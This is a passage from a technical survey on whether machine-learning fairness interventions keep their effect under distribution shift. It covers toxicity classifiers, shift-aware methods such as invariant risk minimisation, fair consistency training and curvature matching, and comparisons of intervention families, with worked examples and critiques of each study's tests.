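Only the bird dataset, Waterbirds, includes a deliberate shift. Its sensitive attribute is the background, which is either land or water. About three-quarters of the training images have the same kind of background, but the test images are evenly split. The interventions looked far better here. The equalized odds gap was 33 points for the untreated model, 9 for resampling and 2 for DFR. Tan and colleagues warn that such datasets may make fairness problems look easier than they are. The shift is also a weak test of transfer for equalized odds because, as with the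 synthetic digit images, a change in the mix of images alone should not change a model's error rates.

The study also covered models that handle both images and text, from the older image-text matcher CLIP to large vision-language models such as Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 4 Scout. The large models answered questions about the images without training on the seven datasets. However, the images may have been in the models' original training data, so this is not a clean test of shift. The researchers also did not apply a fairness intervention to the large models. Larger models were not consistently fairer: averaged over the datasets, the accuracy gap grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points between the smallest and largest LLaVA models, but shrank from 10.5 to 3.2 between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models.

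SFID, one of two interventions tested on CLIP, reduced the equalized odds gap on CelebA from 16 points to 4. On one of the skin datasets, the gap rose from 10 points to 14, though this could be due to chance. Both interventions could use validation images from each dataset, so this too was a refitting test.

### Toxic comments on a different forum

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive comments. Much of the research uses Civil Comments, a dataset of about 2 million comments from news sites. The dataset is also used for a task in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts. Annotators recorded which groups about 450,000 of the comments were about. Around 28% of comments about Black people are labeled toxic, compared with 11% overall, so a model can learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of abuse.

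In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), Adragna, Madras and colleagues resampled the comments to make this clue misleading. In their two training sets, 80% and 90% of the comments about a group were toxic, compared with 10% in the test set. Half of all comments in each set were toxic, and half were about the group.

They compared ordinary logistic regression with invariant risk minimisation, which trains one model on several populations and discourages it from using clues whose meaning varies between them. The method minimises

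Σ [ error in population e + λ × (slope of that error)² ],

where the sum runs over the training populations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope measures how fast the error would change if all the model's outputs were scaled up or down slightly. If rescaling would reduce the error in one population, the model is not the best fit for that population, and the penalty grows. A clue that predicts toxicity more strongly in one training set than in the other therefore becomes expensive to use.

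The table gives results on the test set. The equalized odds gap is the average of two differences, as in the study by An and colleagues.

| Group the comment is about | Accuracy, untreated | Accuracy, invariant | Gap, untreated | Gap, invariant | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 48.2% | 58.1% | 49.6 points | 29.8 points | 19.8 points |
| Muslims | 48.6% | 57.0% | 48.8 points | 32.5 points | 16.3 points |
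| LGBTQ people | 55.7% | 60.5% | 38.2 points | 23.6 points | 14.6 points |
| People with mental illness or learning disabilities | 63.0% | 62.5% | 26.9 points | 25.0 points | 1.9 points |

These effects on the target are large for three of the four groups. But the invariant model still had gaps of 24 to 33 points, and its accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Adragna and colleagues did not report the gaps on comments like those in training, so it is unclear how much of each gap the shift caused.

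Demographic parity is misleading here because 10% of the test comments about the group were toxic, compared with 90% of the other comments. A perfect classifier would therefore have a demographic parity gap of 80 points, so the invariant model's gap of 2 to 5 points is not a sign of success.

The tuning also favoured both models. The researchers tried 50 combinations of settings for each model and chose the one with the best combined accuracy on the source and the test set, which a real user could not do. They limited the number of combinations to reduce this advantage.

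To find out what the invariant model had learned, they tested two ways of representing the comments. When they used the sum of each comment's word vectors (lists of numbers that encode meaning), the model was right for 62% of the test comments. When they used the average, which removes information about length, accuracy fell to exactly 50%, so the model had apparently relied on comment length. This clue worked in both training sets and in the test set, but would probably fail on a platform with a strict character limit. A method that looks for stable clues can only rule out those that vary among its training populations.

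*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* takes a similar approach with comments about women.

In that 2025 paper, the researchers linked toxicity to mentions of women in part of the training data, then tested models on comments without this link. Their method lost less accuracy than ordinary training on resampled data, but this does not show that the gap between groups was smaller.

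*Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) uses a second model that recognises gender to remove gender information from a text classifier. When the researchers trained this second model on a different but similar dataset, the classifier's accuracy and fairness hardly changed. This is useful to a developer who has no gender labels, but the researchers did not test the classifier itself on a new population in this experiment.

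### The person mentioned and the person judged

The sensitive attribute in these toxicity studies describes the people a comment is about, whereas in the lending and hospital examples it describes the person the model makes a decision about. The decision in the toxicity studies affects the person who wrote the comment, so a small gap between comments that mention Muslims and comments that don't doesn't guarantee that Muslim and non-Muslim writers are treated equally.

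Suppose a classifier removes 30% of harmless comments that mention Muslims and 10% of other harmless comments. On one forum, half of the harmless comments by Muslim writers mention Muslims, compared with 5% of those by other writers. Muslim writers then lose 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20% of their harmless comments, and other writers lose 11%. On a second forum, Muslim writers mention Muslims in only 10% of their harmless comments, so they lose 12%, while other writers still lose 11%. The gap between the two groups of writers falls from 9 percentage points to 1, although the gap between comments that mention Muslims and those that don't is 20 points on both forums.

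The kinds of shift also mean different things in text. A demographic shift is a change in which groups the comments discuss, and it can happen overnight after a news event. The link between mentioning a group and abusing it depends on the forum. Adragna and colleagues contrast white supremacist sites, where a mention of another race may strongly predict toxicity, with more welcoming ones. Annotators can identify the groups mentioned from the comments themselves, so a website can measure the gap between those groups on a new forum without asking its users for their race or religion. It would still need that information to measure the gap between groups of writers.

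## Do methods designed for shift work better?

In experiments by their designers, methods built for distribution shift usually left smaller gaps between groups than ordinary fairness interventions did. But the designers chose the shifts, often ones that matched the method's assumptions, and a simpler fix sometimes did almost as well. The methods differ mainly in what the user must know about the target population: the causes of the shift, the new group proportions, its members' features, or nothing.

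### When the user knows what causes the shift

Singh and colleagues use the independence conditions described earlier to choose a model's inputs. The user supplies labelled source data, a fairness metric and a causal graph with arrows for every shift they expect. The method needs no target data.

1. Train an ordinary model on every possible subset of the inputs and measure its error on held-out source data.
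2. Starting with the most accurate subset, check in the graph whether it meets both the condition for accuracy and the condition for the chosen fairness metric.
3. Take the first subset that passes, and train a model on those inputs with a fairness constraint, for example by the reductions method.
4. If no subset passes, report that there is no solution.

Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets and thirty have more than a billion, so with many inputs the user has to discard unhelpful ones first.

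The method guarantees that, among all models that satisfy the fairness constraint, the chosen one has the lowest worst-case error over all targets that meet the two conditions. The proof uses a target where the discarded inputs are pure noise. This target still meets the conditions, and no fair model can do better on it than one that ignores the noise. The guarantee covers demographic parity, equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates, but not equalized odds, the metric used in most of the experiments.

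In simulated flu data, a model without the unreliable temperature readings stayed accurate as the shift grew, but it was less fair than a model with all the inputs until the researchers added the fairness constraint. When the shift was small, leaving out temperature mostly just reduced accuracy. The researchers also predicted kidney injury in about 24,000 intensive-care patients, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They removed half the women from the source data and deleted the results of one blood test for half the target patients. Dropping that test from the inputs made the model more accurate on the target data. Adding the constraint then reduced unfairness by 47% and a measure of accuracy by 0.8%. But the researchers filled in the deleted results with the average value, so a better way of handling missing data might have helped as much as dropping the test.

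Many shifts leave no usable inputs. Suppose an input X affects the outcome, and in the new place it is higher by an unknown amount γ, but only in one group. Let A be 1 for that group and 0 for the other, and suppose X averages 1 and 0 in the two groups on the source. If a linear model predicts β₁X + β₂A, its demographic parity gap is

gap = | β₁(1 + γ) + β₂ |.

On the source γ is zero, so setting β₂ to −β₁ closes the gap. On the target the gap is then |β₁γ|, which could be any size, and the source data contain no information about the value of γ on the target. Dropping X would instead violate the condition for accuracy, as dropping exposure to the virus would in the earlier flu example.

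Each part of a compound shift can rule out more inputs. A direct arrow from the environment to the outcome, which Schrouff and colleagues found in their skin data, alone makes every subset of inputs fail the condition for accuracy. The method then returns no model, which is safer than returning an unfair one but leaves the user with nothing to deploy.

### When the user knows the new group proportions

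*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that requires less knowledge, needing only the new proportions of a demographic group or a range for them. According to An and colleagues' summary, the method combines reweighting with a fairness test and returns a model only if the test shows, with high confidence, that the model will be fair under the new proportions.

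Changing the proportions of the sensitive groups does not alter the gap between them, so this guarantee matters when some other characteristic shifts. Suppose a model approves men more often than women, by 2 percentage points among young applicants and by 10 among old ones, and both sexes have the same mix of ages. If 75% of source applicants are young, the source gap is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 points. If the user knows only that at least half of the target applicants will be young, the worst possible gap is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 points. With a 3-point margin of error, the user can be confident that the gap is at most 9 points, and would get this model with a tolerance of 10 points but not with a tolerance of 8.

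A larger sample would shrink the margin of error, so the same model could pass with more data. The guarantee also requires that nothing else changes. If older applicants in the new state have different incomes from older applicants in the home state, the 10-point figure no longer applies.

### When the user has target records without outcomes

Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, assume that only the features and group membership change, and use unlabelled records from the target. If the user instead weights the source examples to match the target, as described earlier, a few examples can dominate the training when people like them are common on the target but rare on the source. Rezaei and colleagues avoid this by making the model less certain about such people. Before fairness comes in, the model's log-odds for a person with features x are

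log-odds = P_source(x) / P_target(x) × (θ · x),

where θ is a set of learned weights. Suppose θ · x is 2. The model predicts a probability of 88% if such people are equally common in both places, 62% if they are a quarter as common on the source, and 55% if they are a tenth as common.

For equal opportunity, the user also needs to know which people on the target have the positive outcome. The method replaces this missing information with an adversary that makes pessimistic guesses:

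1. Estimate how common each kind of person is in the two samples.
2. Use the cautious model above to estimate how many positives each group has on the target.
3. Let the adversary assign outcome probabilities that make the model's loss and fairness penalty as large as possible. They must reproduce certain averages in the source data and the estimated number of positives in each group.
4. Find the predictions that do best against this adversary.
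5. Change the weight of the fairness penalty until the gap, calculated with the adversary's outcomes, is zero.

The gap is therefore zero for one pessimistic guess about the outcomes, which does not prove that it is small for the real ones.

The researchers tested the method on COMPAS and three smaller datasets on German credit, drug use and heart rhythm. They drew a source and a target sample from each dataset so that the two differed along the first principal component, the direction in which the features vary most. The method had the smallest average equal opportunity gap in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered three strengths of shift on each dataset. In four of those ten, it also made no more errors than the best alternative. The alternatives included post-processing, constrained training and constrained training on reweighted source data. On the German data, the gaps for all three grew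 with the shift.

The comparison was fair in that the researchers tuned the models as if there were no shift, as a real user would have to. But they estimated how common each kind of person was from the first two principal components, which include the direction along which they had created the shift. A real user would not know that direction, and the results on the drug data were highly sensitive to these estimates. The samples were also small, with about 180 people per sample in the heart data and 279 features for each person. On COMPAS, the fairness penalty added little under the larger shifts, since the cautious model was nearly as fair without it.

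All the shifts were covariate shifts by design. WhyShift's results suggest that the relationship between features and outcome often changes too. The method does not protect against that change. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2023) addresses the same kind of shift as the method does, but for cases where only a few unlabelled target records are available.

An and colleagues use unlabelled target data in a different way. They assume that the right answer for a given image is the same in both places, and train a network to give the same answer when an image changes in ways that should not matter. Their method, fair consistency training, works as follows:

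1. Train on labelled source images with an ordinary fairness intervention, such as LAFTR.
2. Have the current network guess the labels of source and target images, and keep only its confident guesses.
3. Alter those images at random, and train the network to give the altered versions the same labels.
4. Calculate the loss from step 3 separately for each combination of group and guessed label, and give more weight to combinations with few confident guesses.
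5. Repeat with the updated network.

If the network makes 400 confident guesses for each of three combinations and 100 for the fourth, the fourth gets four times the weight of each of the others. Without step 4, the network would mostly improve on the groups it already handles well.

A theorem limits the equalized odds gap on the two populations combined:

gap ≤ 2/(c−1) × (γ + μ + cR).

Here γ is the unfairness of the network that guesses the labels, μ is how often the final network may disagree with it, and R is the share of images, in the worst group, for which some alteration changes the answer. The constant c, which must be above 3, describes how easily alterations connect images within a group. With c = 5, γ = 0.05, μ = 0.10 and R = 0.02, the limit is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, or 12.5 points. But c is a property of an unknown distribution, and the theorem assumes a network that is already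 fair on the target. An and colleagues acknowledge that no such network is available in practice, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee its results.

The table adds consistency training to the earlier test of transfer from UTKFace to FairFace. Domain-adversarial training makes the network's internal representations of source and target images hard to tell apart.

| Model | Accuracy, FairFace | Equalized odds gap, FairFace |
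|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 74.5% | 9.9 points |
| LAFTR | 74.4% | 9.8 points |
| LAFTR with ordinary consistency training | 83.9% | 9.3 points |
| LAFTR with fair consistency training | 85.5% | 5.7 points |
| CFair | 73.5% | 7.3 points |
| CFair with domain-adversarial training | 74.6% | 5.3 points |
| CFair with ordinary consistency training | 83.1% | 7.9 points |
| CFair with fair consistency training | 84.5% | 5.4 points |

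Ordinary consistency training made the network much more accurate but hardly fairer. Balancing the groups then reduced the gap by 2.5 to 3.6 points. The two versions are otherwise alike, so this is good evidence that the balancing step reduced the gap.

The target images may matter less than the design suggests. Leaving them out of the consistency step lowered accuracy to 82.4%, but the gap was still only 5.9 points. Most of the gain in fairness seems to come from the random alterations and the balancing, which a developer could use without any target data.

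The method of An and colleagues depends on knowing which changes to the data are harmless. Cropping a photograph does not change the person in it, but tabular data have no obvious equivalent, so the method used small random changes for those. When income models were trained in California, it still produced a smaller gap between men and women than LAFTR did in most other states.

### When base rates change within groups

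*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proposes a post-processing method that uses unlabelled target records to restore demographic parity after label shift within groups.

The first step is to estimate each group's new base rate. Under this kind of shift, the group's true and false positive rates stay the same, so its selection rate on the target reveals the base rate:

base rate = (selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

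Suppose the true and false positive rates are 0.8 and 0.2, and the model now selects 38% of the group. The new base rate is then (0.38 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 30%. Another method starts with a guess at the base rate, corrects each person's predicted probability to match it, and uses the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess. It repeats these steps until the estimate stabilizes.

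The second step corrects the probabilities by adding the same constant to the log-odds of everyone in the group:

constant = log[ new base rate / (1 − new base rate) ] − log[ old base rate / (1 − old base rate) ].

If the base rate was 50% and is now 30%, the constant is log(0.3/0.7) − log(0.5/0.5) = −0.85. A person with a predicted probability of 70% has log-odds of 0.85. Adding the constant gives log-odds of zero, so the corrected probability is 50%.

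The third step resets the thresholds. For each of many candidate selection rates, the method finds the threshold for each group that would select that share of its members in the target data. It then uses the new base rates and the error rates from the source data to estimate the error at each selection rate, and picks the rate with the lowest estimate.

The estimates are less reliable for weak models. A 2-point sampling error in the selection rate shifts the estimated base rate by 2/0.6 = 3.3 points in this example, but would shift it by 2/0.2 = 10 points if TPR − FPR were only 0.2. In simulations, about 500 target records per group were enough to bring the demographic parity gap below 5 points.

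In the main simulation, the two groups' base rates swapped, from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%. The equalized odds gap here is the sum of the two differences in error rates between the groups.

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation to the target | 82.7% | 10.6 points | 2.9 points |
| New thresholds only | 81.0% | 2.3 points | 14.9 points |
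| Corrected probabilities and new thresholds | 81.0% | 2.0 points | 15.2 points |

Correcting the probabilities made almost no difference because adding a constant to everyone's log-odds does not change their order within a group. A group's top 40% are the same people before and after, so the correction can only affect which selection rate the method picks. A user who wants demographic parity and has unlabelled target records can therefore get nearly all the benefit by resetting ordinary thresholds on those records. However, the new thresholds also raised the equalized odds gap from 3 points to about 15, so a user who cares about error rates would be better off leaving the model alone under this shift.

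On UCI Adult, where the researchers resampled the data to change the base rates of men and women, the full method reduced demographic parity gaps from 15 to 22 points in the unadapted model to 1.3 points or less. But the unadapted model apparently had no fairness intervention. The paper doesn't compare the method with a model whose thresholds were fitted for demographic parity on the source data and then left unchanged. It also describes planned tests of changes over time on COMPAS and a medical spending survey, but gives no results for them.

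*Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* addresses a related problem, a change in the association between group and outcome, by resampling the data before training. In the earlier reweighting example, group 2's positives rose from 100 to 200 on the target and its negatives fell from 400 to 300. A user who expected this change could sample that group's positives twice as often and its negatives three-quarters as often, then apply an ordinary intervention. Resampling this way requires an estimate of the new association. LAFTR's earlier results on computer-generated images suggest that it is less necessary for equalized odds.

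### When the user knows nothing about the target

Two methods use only source data and make no assumption about which part of the distribution will change. Both are designed to make the model less sensitive to change in general.

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, argue that ordinary interventions give the groups similar losses but don't account for how quickly those losses rise when the data change. They measure this by the curvature of the loss. Suppose a model's loss is 0.3 in both groups, and a change of size d raises it by ½ × curvature × d². If the curvature is 1 in the majority and 4 in the minority, a change of size 0.5 raises the majority's loss to 0.43 and the minority's to 0.80.

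Their method, curvature matching, adds three steps to adversarial training:

1. Estimate the curvature for each training example from how much the gradient of its loss changes after a small nudge.
2. Compare the distributions of these curvatures in the two groups, using the maximum mean discrepancy described earlier.
3. Add the difference to the training loss as a penalty.

The method has no formal guarantee. The main test used models trained on UCI Adult, which dates from the 1990s, and applied them to census data from 2014 and 2015, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The table gives equalized odds gaps in percentage points, again as the sum of two differences. Adversarial debiasing is a form of adversarial training that acts on the network's output, while LAFTR acts on its internal representation.

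| Method | Adult test set | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 15.5 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| LAFTR | 12.0 | 14.0 | 14.8 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 5.9 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| Curvature matching | 4.8 | 6.3 | 8.2 |

LAFTR's effect disappeared by 2015. Adversarial debiasing's effect fell by about half, from 9.5 points to 4.5. (Another table in the paper lists its 2015 gap as 12.4, which would leave an effect of only 2.3.) Curvature matching had the smallest gap in every year, but much of its lead existed before the shift. Its gap grew by 3.4 points between the Adult test set and 2015, compared with 4.2 for adversarial debiasing. Its 2015 result also varied by about 1.3 points between runs, and the paper doesn't report this variation for the other methods.

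LAFTR, the ordinary intervention, kept nearly all of its effect when Wang and colleagues tested it under slight shifts. They added a little random noise to statistics about American neighbourhoods, which the models used to predict violent crime, and compared neighbourhoods with high and low shares of Black residents. LAFTR's gap between these groups was 28.8 points without noise and 29.0 or 32.2 with it, depending on the kind of noise, while the untreated model's gap stayed between 60 and 64. These results count against Wang and colleagues' conclusion that even slight shifts can easily break the fairness of existing methods. Their results across two decades of economic change don't support that conclusion either, because that shift was not slight.

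The best evidence for curvature matching comes from a test of gender recognition in celebrity photographs, which compared people labelled "chubby" with everyone else. After training on young faces, LAFTR reduced the gap between the two groups by 6.4 points on other young faces, 4.6 on older faces and 5.6 on heavily compressed images. Curvature matching reduced it by 5.9, 7.3 and 9.9 points respectively. All the interventions lowered accuracy from about 86% to 80%.

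*Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* starts from a simple inequality for demographic parity:

gap on target ≤ gap on source + change in group 1's average prediction + change in group 2's average prediction.

An ordinary fairness penalty reduces only the first term. To limit the other two without target data, the method relies on an argument that a change in the data affects the average loss in the same way as some change in the model's weights. It then prepares for the worst small change in the weights:

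1. For each group, find the direction in which changing the weights raises the average prediction fastest.
2. Move the weights a fixed distance in that direction and record how much the group's average prediction rises.
3. Return to the original weights, and add both groups' rises and the ordinary fairness penalty to the training loss.

This weight-perturbation method would give a guarantee if users knew how large a weight change corresponds to the coming shift, but nobody does. It also uses a linear approximation of the worst change, so the researchers expect it to work best under mild shifts.

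They tested it on the moves between states and years described earlier, and on data resampled as in the tests by Rezaei and colleagues. Sex was the sensitive attribute. The table shows demographic parity gaps on the target, in percentage points, including those for fair consistency training.

| Task and shift | Untreated | Fairness penalty | Adversarial training | Fair consistency | Weight perturbation |
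|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, mild resampled shift | 15.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| Adult, strong resampled shift | 15.2 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| Census income, strong resampled shift | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Census income, 2016 to 2018 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Census income, Michigan to California | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 1.4 |

Weight perturbation beat the plain fairness penalty in four of these five rows and was the best method in two. The exception was the strong shift in the census income data, where the plain penalty had a smaller gap and higher accuracy (78.2%, compared with 74.2%). Under the mild shift on Adult, weight perturbation had a much smaller gap than the plain penalty but was about 2 points less accurate. A stronger plain penalty might have achieved some of the same improvement for the same loss of accuracy.

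The ordinary penalty also lost little effectiveness under the resampled shifts. On Adult, its gap was 3.7 or 3.8 points at every strength of shift, while the untreated model's gap stayed near 15. On German credit, by contrast, gaps grew as Rezaei and colleagues increased the shift by the same procedure. The German credit samples had only 400 people each, so chance may explain part of the difference.

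### Were the tests fair?

The table summarises who made the shifts in these tests and whether other researchers among those covered here have tested the method.

| Method | Target data needed | Shifts in the designers' tests | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal feature selection | None, but a causal graph | Simulated, or made by altering hospital records | No |
| Robust fair classification | Features and groups | Resampled to be covariate shifts | No |
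| Fair consistency training | Features and groups | Synthetic images; natural shifts between face datasets and states | Yes |
| Target-aware post-processing | Features and groups | Simulated or resampled to be label shifts within groups | No |
| Curvature matching | None | Natural shifts between census years; faces by age; added noise or compression | No |
| Weight perturbation | None | Resampled covariate shifts; natural shifts between states and years | No |

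Researchers have tested causal feature selection, robust fair classification and target-aware post-processing only on shifts that satisfied the methods' assumptions. Those tests do not show how much fairness a model loses when the assumptions are slightly wrong, as they usually are for shifts between real hospitals or states.

Another concern is that Wang and colleagues chose the weight of the curvature penalty using one of their test sets, the neighbourhood data with added noise. They set it to 1 because that gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness on those data. With a weight of 0.1, the gap was 39 points instead of 29. With a weight of 0.1 on the adversarial part of the loss, the gap was 67 points, so the method still relies heavily on the ordinary intervention inside it.

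Fair consistency training did poorly in tests by other researchers. In the census tests above, it always left a larger demographic parity gap than the plain fairness penalty, partly because it targets equalized odds while the penalty targets demographic parity. But it did not improve equal opportunity in the move from Michigan to California either. The gap was 3.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the untreated model and 2.2 for the plain penalty. In the tests by Lin and colleagues on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, it had the largest gaps between racial groups of the five methods reported earlier. Neither set of tests matched the conditions the method was designed for, because tabular data lack natural alterations and a sketch differs from a photograph by far more than a crop or a change of colour.

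## Does any kind of intervention last better than the others?

No family of interventions has clearly lasted better than the rest when the population changes. The table groups the tests described earlier by family. Where it gives two numbers, they are the percentage-point gaps on the target with and without the intervention.

| Family | Study | What changed | Result on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
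| Resampling | Kurian and colleagues | Patients' ages | Slightly better than no intervention at Stanford, worse in Boston |
| Reweighing with a fairness penalty | Ghodsi and colleagues | State | Smaller gaps in error rates |
| Constrained training | *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* | State | 7.9 instead of 12.2 |
| Constrained training | *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* | State | 2.9 instead of 5.2 |
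| Constrained training | Ding and colleagues | Year | Effect barely changed |
| Adversarial training | *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* | State | 1.0 instead of 5.2 |
| Adversarial training | Wang and colleagues | Two decades | 14.8 or 10.2 instead of 14.7, depending on the method |
| Adversarial training | An and colleagues | Face dataset | 9.8 or 7.3 instead of 9.9, depending on the method |
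| Adversarial training | Yang and colleagues | Hospital | Smaller gaps on average for one method |
| Aligned representations | Parikh and colleagues | Base rates | Equalized odds gap stayed small, demographic parity gap grew |
| Post-processing | *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* | State | 4.0 instead of 12.2 |
| Post-processing | Ding and colleagues | State or year | Unpredictable between states, stable over years |
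| Post-processing | Schrouff and colleagues | Hospital unit | 16 instead of 5 |
| Ten methods from several families | Zong and colleagues | Hospital or scanner | No significant difference |
| Built for shift | An and colleagues | Face dataset | 5.7 instead of 9.9 |
| Built for shift | Wang and colleagues | Two decades | 8.2 instead of 14.7 |
| Built for shift | *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* | State | 1.4 instead of 5.2 |
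| Built for shift | Adragna and colleagues | Link between group and toxicity | 29.8 instead of 49.6 |

Among the ordinary families of intervention, only constrained training has been tested several times here without a failure, but all of those tests used census data. Post-processing also reduced the gap in the California test. It clearly failed in a hospital, where no study in the table tried constrained training. Researchers compared the two families on the same shift in the California test, and which one did better depended on the metric.

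### Comparing interventions on equal terms

The studies also started from different models. The California test used logistic regression, the Michigan test used small neural networks, and Ding and colleagues used tree ensembles. An intervention can appear effective merely because the model it was applied to already performed well.

When two interventions are applied to different models, one may give more accurate results only because its model predicts better. Suppose a tree ensemble trained with a fairness constraint is right for 79% of people, and a logistic regression with group thresholds is right for 76%, with the same gap between groups. Without any fairness requirement, the ensemble might be right for 82% and the regression for 78%. The constraint would then have lowered accuracy by 3 points and the thresholds by 2.

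Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, remove this advantage by undoing each intervention before comparing the models. They call this unprocessing. For each of the five folktables tasks, with four racial groups, they did the following:

1. Train 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method (including no method), with randomly chosen settings.
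2. Choose new group thresholds for every model that maximise its accuracy and ignore fairness.
3. Pick the single model that is most accurate after this step.
4. For each permitted equalized odds gap, in steps of 1 point, find the group thresholds that make this model most accurate.
5. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on held-out people.

Step 4 also corrects a disadvantage that post-processing had in earlier comparisons. Researchers usually made it close the gap completely, while other methods could leave some of the gap open and keep more accuracy. This may be why Agarwal and colleagues found that post-processing sometimes made more errors than the reductions method.

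The thresholds matched or beat all the other models on every task, within the margins of error. The same was true in further tests with only two racial groups and on a survey of medical spending. Methods that alter the data before training did poorly, while the reductions method and a constrained form of gradient boosting did best among the other methods. But on three of the five tasks, the most accurate model in step 3 came from a fairness method, possibly because fairness methods can use much more computing power in training. The reductions method took about ten times as long as ordinary gradient boosting.

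The result fits a theorem by Hardt and colleagues, which shows that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, post-processing them is close to the best way to achieve equalized odds. Models trained on large tabular datasets probably meet this condition, but Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

They also split each dataset at random, so they did not test transfer. Their ranking would hold on a target distribution only if the scores stayed close to the best possible, which a conditional shift can prevent, and the thresholds kept giving the groups similar error rates.

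Even when every error rate carries over, the ranking can change. Suppose two models both satisfy equalized odds. The first has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, and the second has rates of 60% and 10%. On a source where half of people have the positive outcome, the first model is right for 80% and the second for 75%. On a target where only 20% have that outcome, the first is still right for 80% but the second is now right for

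0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%.

Neither model has become less fair, but the better choice on the source is now the worse one.

### Are tree ensembles enough?

An untreated model can also compare better with fairness interventions than researchers expect. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight tabular datasets, using more than 340,000 configurations. The models included three fairness interventions built on gradient-boosted trees, seven methods that train neural networks for various worst cases, and four ordinary tree ensembles. Each dataset had four groups, defined by two attributes such as race and sex.

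The tree ensembles matched or beat the other methods on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the difference in accuracy between groups. Another method had higher worst-group accuracy on only two datasets, and neither difference was significant. Trees also took far less computing time to tune. On the income data, about 12,000 runs of one tree method took a day on an ordinary CPU, while 3,250 runs of a worst-case method took 58 days of GPU time.

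The comparison does not separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the model type, because the worst-case methods only work with models whose parameters can be adjusted smoothly, which rules out trees. A neural network trained with a worst-case method might do worse than a tree ensemble only because neural networks are weaker on tabular data.

Gardner and colleagues describe testing on a single subgroup as an extreme case of subgroup shift. This is reasonable for changes in group proportions. If each group keeps its own distribution of features and outcomes, then

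accuracy on target = Σ (share of group g on target) × (accuracy on group g),

which can never be lower than worst-group accuracy. A tree ensemble with high worst-group accuracy is therefore protected against any change in the mix of groups. It has no such protection if the people within a group change. For the comparison to hold then, the new people would have to be about equally hard for all the methods.

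A model can also have high worst-group accuracy and still have a large fairness gap. Ding and colleagues trained a tree ensemble on national data without a fairness intervention, and it selected White and Black people at rates 17.7 percentage points apart. Tree ensembles are a good baseline, but someone who needs demographic parity still needs an intervention.

### The best method depends on the metric

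*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared 10 methods on seven notions of fairness, varying how groups were defined and whether the model's output was a yes-or-no decision or a score. It measured unfairness as a relative difference from the average. If a model selects 50% of all people but 40% of one group, the unfairness is |0.4/0.5 − 1| = 0.2. For each method, it tried several strengths of intervention and reported the best performance within a given limit on unfairness.

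The definition of the groups alone made an untreated model look almost fair or very unfair. These are the violations for its scores on the public health insurance task, where the sensitive attributes were sex, age and race:

| Groups compared | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 0.046 | 0.021 |
| Several attributes, one at a time | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Every combination of attributes | 0.48 | 0.31 |

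Changing the groups also changed which methods worked. Label flipping, which changes some of the outcomes in the training data, met every limit for demographic parity with no loss of AUROC when there were two groups. When several attributes were considered one at a time, it met none of the limits because it could not lower the largest violation enough.

Changing the notion of fairness had a similar effect. Data Repairer weakens the association between the features and the sensitive attribute. When several attributes were considered one at a time, it met the loosest limit for demographic parity with an AUROC of 79.7%, compared with roughly 68% for group thresholds. It met none of the limits for equal opportunity, which it was not designed for, whereas group thresholds met at least one.

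The output format affected group thresholds more than any other method. For yes-or-no decisions with several attributes, only thresholds and the reductions method met the strictest limit for demographic parity. Thresholds were right for 77.5% of people, close to the untreated model's 78.8%, while the reductions method was right for about 50%. For scores, thresholds were among the worst methods, probably because they turn scores into decisions, which discards most of the ranking that AUROC measures. The best method for scores was a training penalty that the same researchers had designed, which kept the untreated model's AUROC of 81.2%. A hospital that shows doctors a risk score and a lender that automates its approvals could therefore reasonably choose different methods.

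Defrance and colleagues also used a dataset of 856 students that contains both people's guesses about each student's results and the real results. They trained models on the biased guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the guesses but more accurate when judged against the real results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses tended to do worse on the real results. This resembles a shift from a biased source to a fairer target, and it suggests that a ranking of methods on source data can be wrong for the target even when the people are the same. However, 856 students are too few to be conclusive.

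The tests in the table at the start of this section also differ in these ways. Some used demographic parity and others equalized odds, which researchers calculated as the average, the sum or the larger of two differences. Comparing the gaps directly can therefore make one family of interventions look better only because of how its researchers measured fairness.

### Chance, tuning and selection

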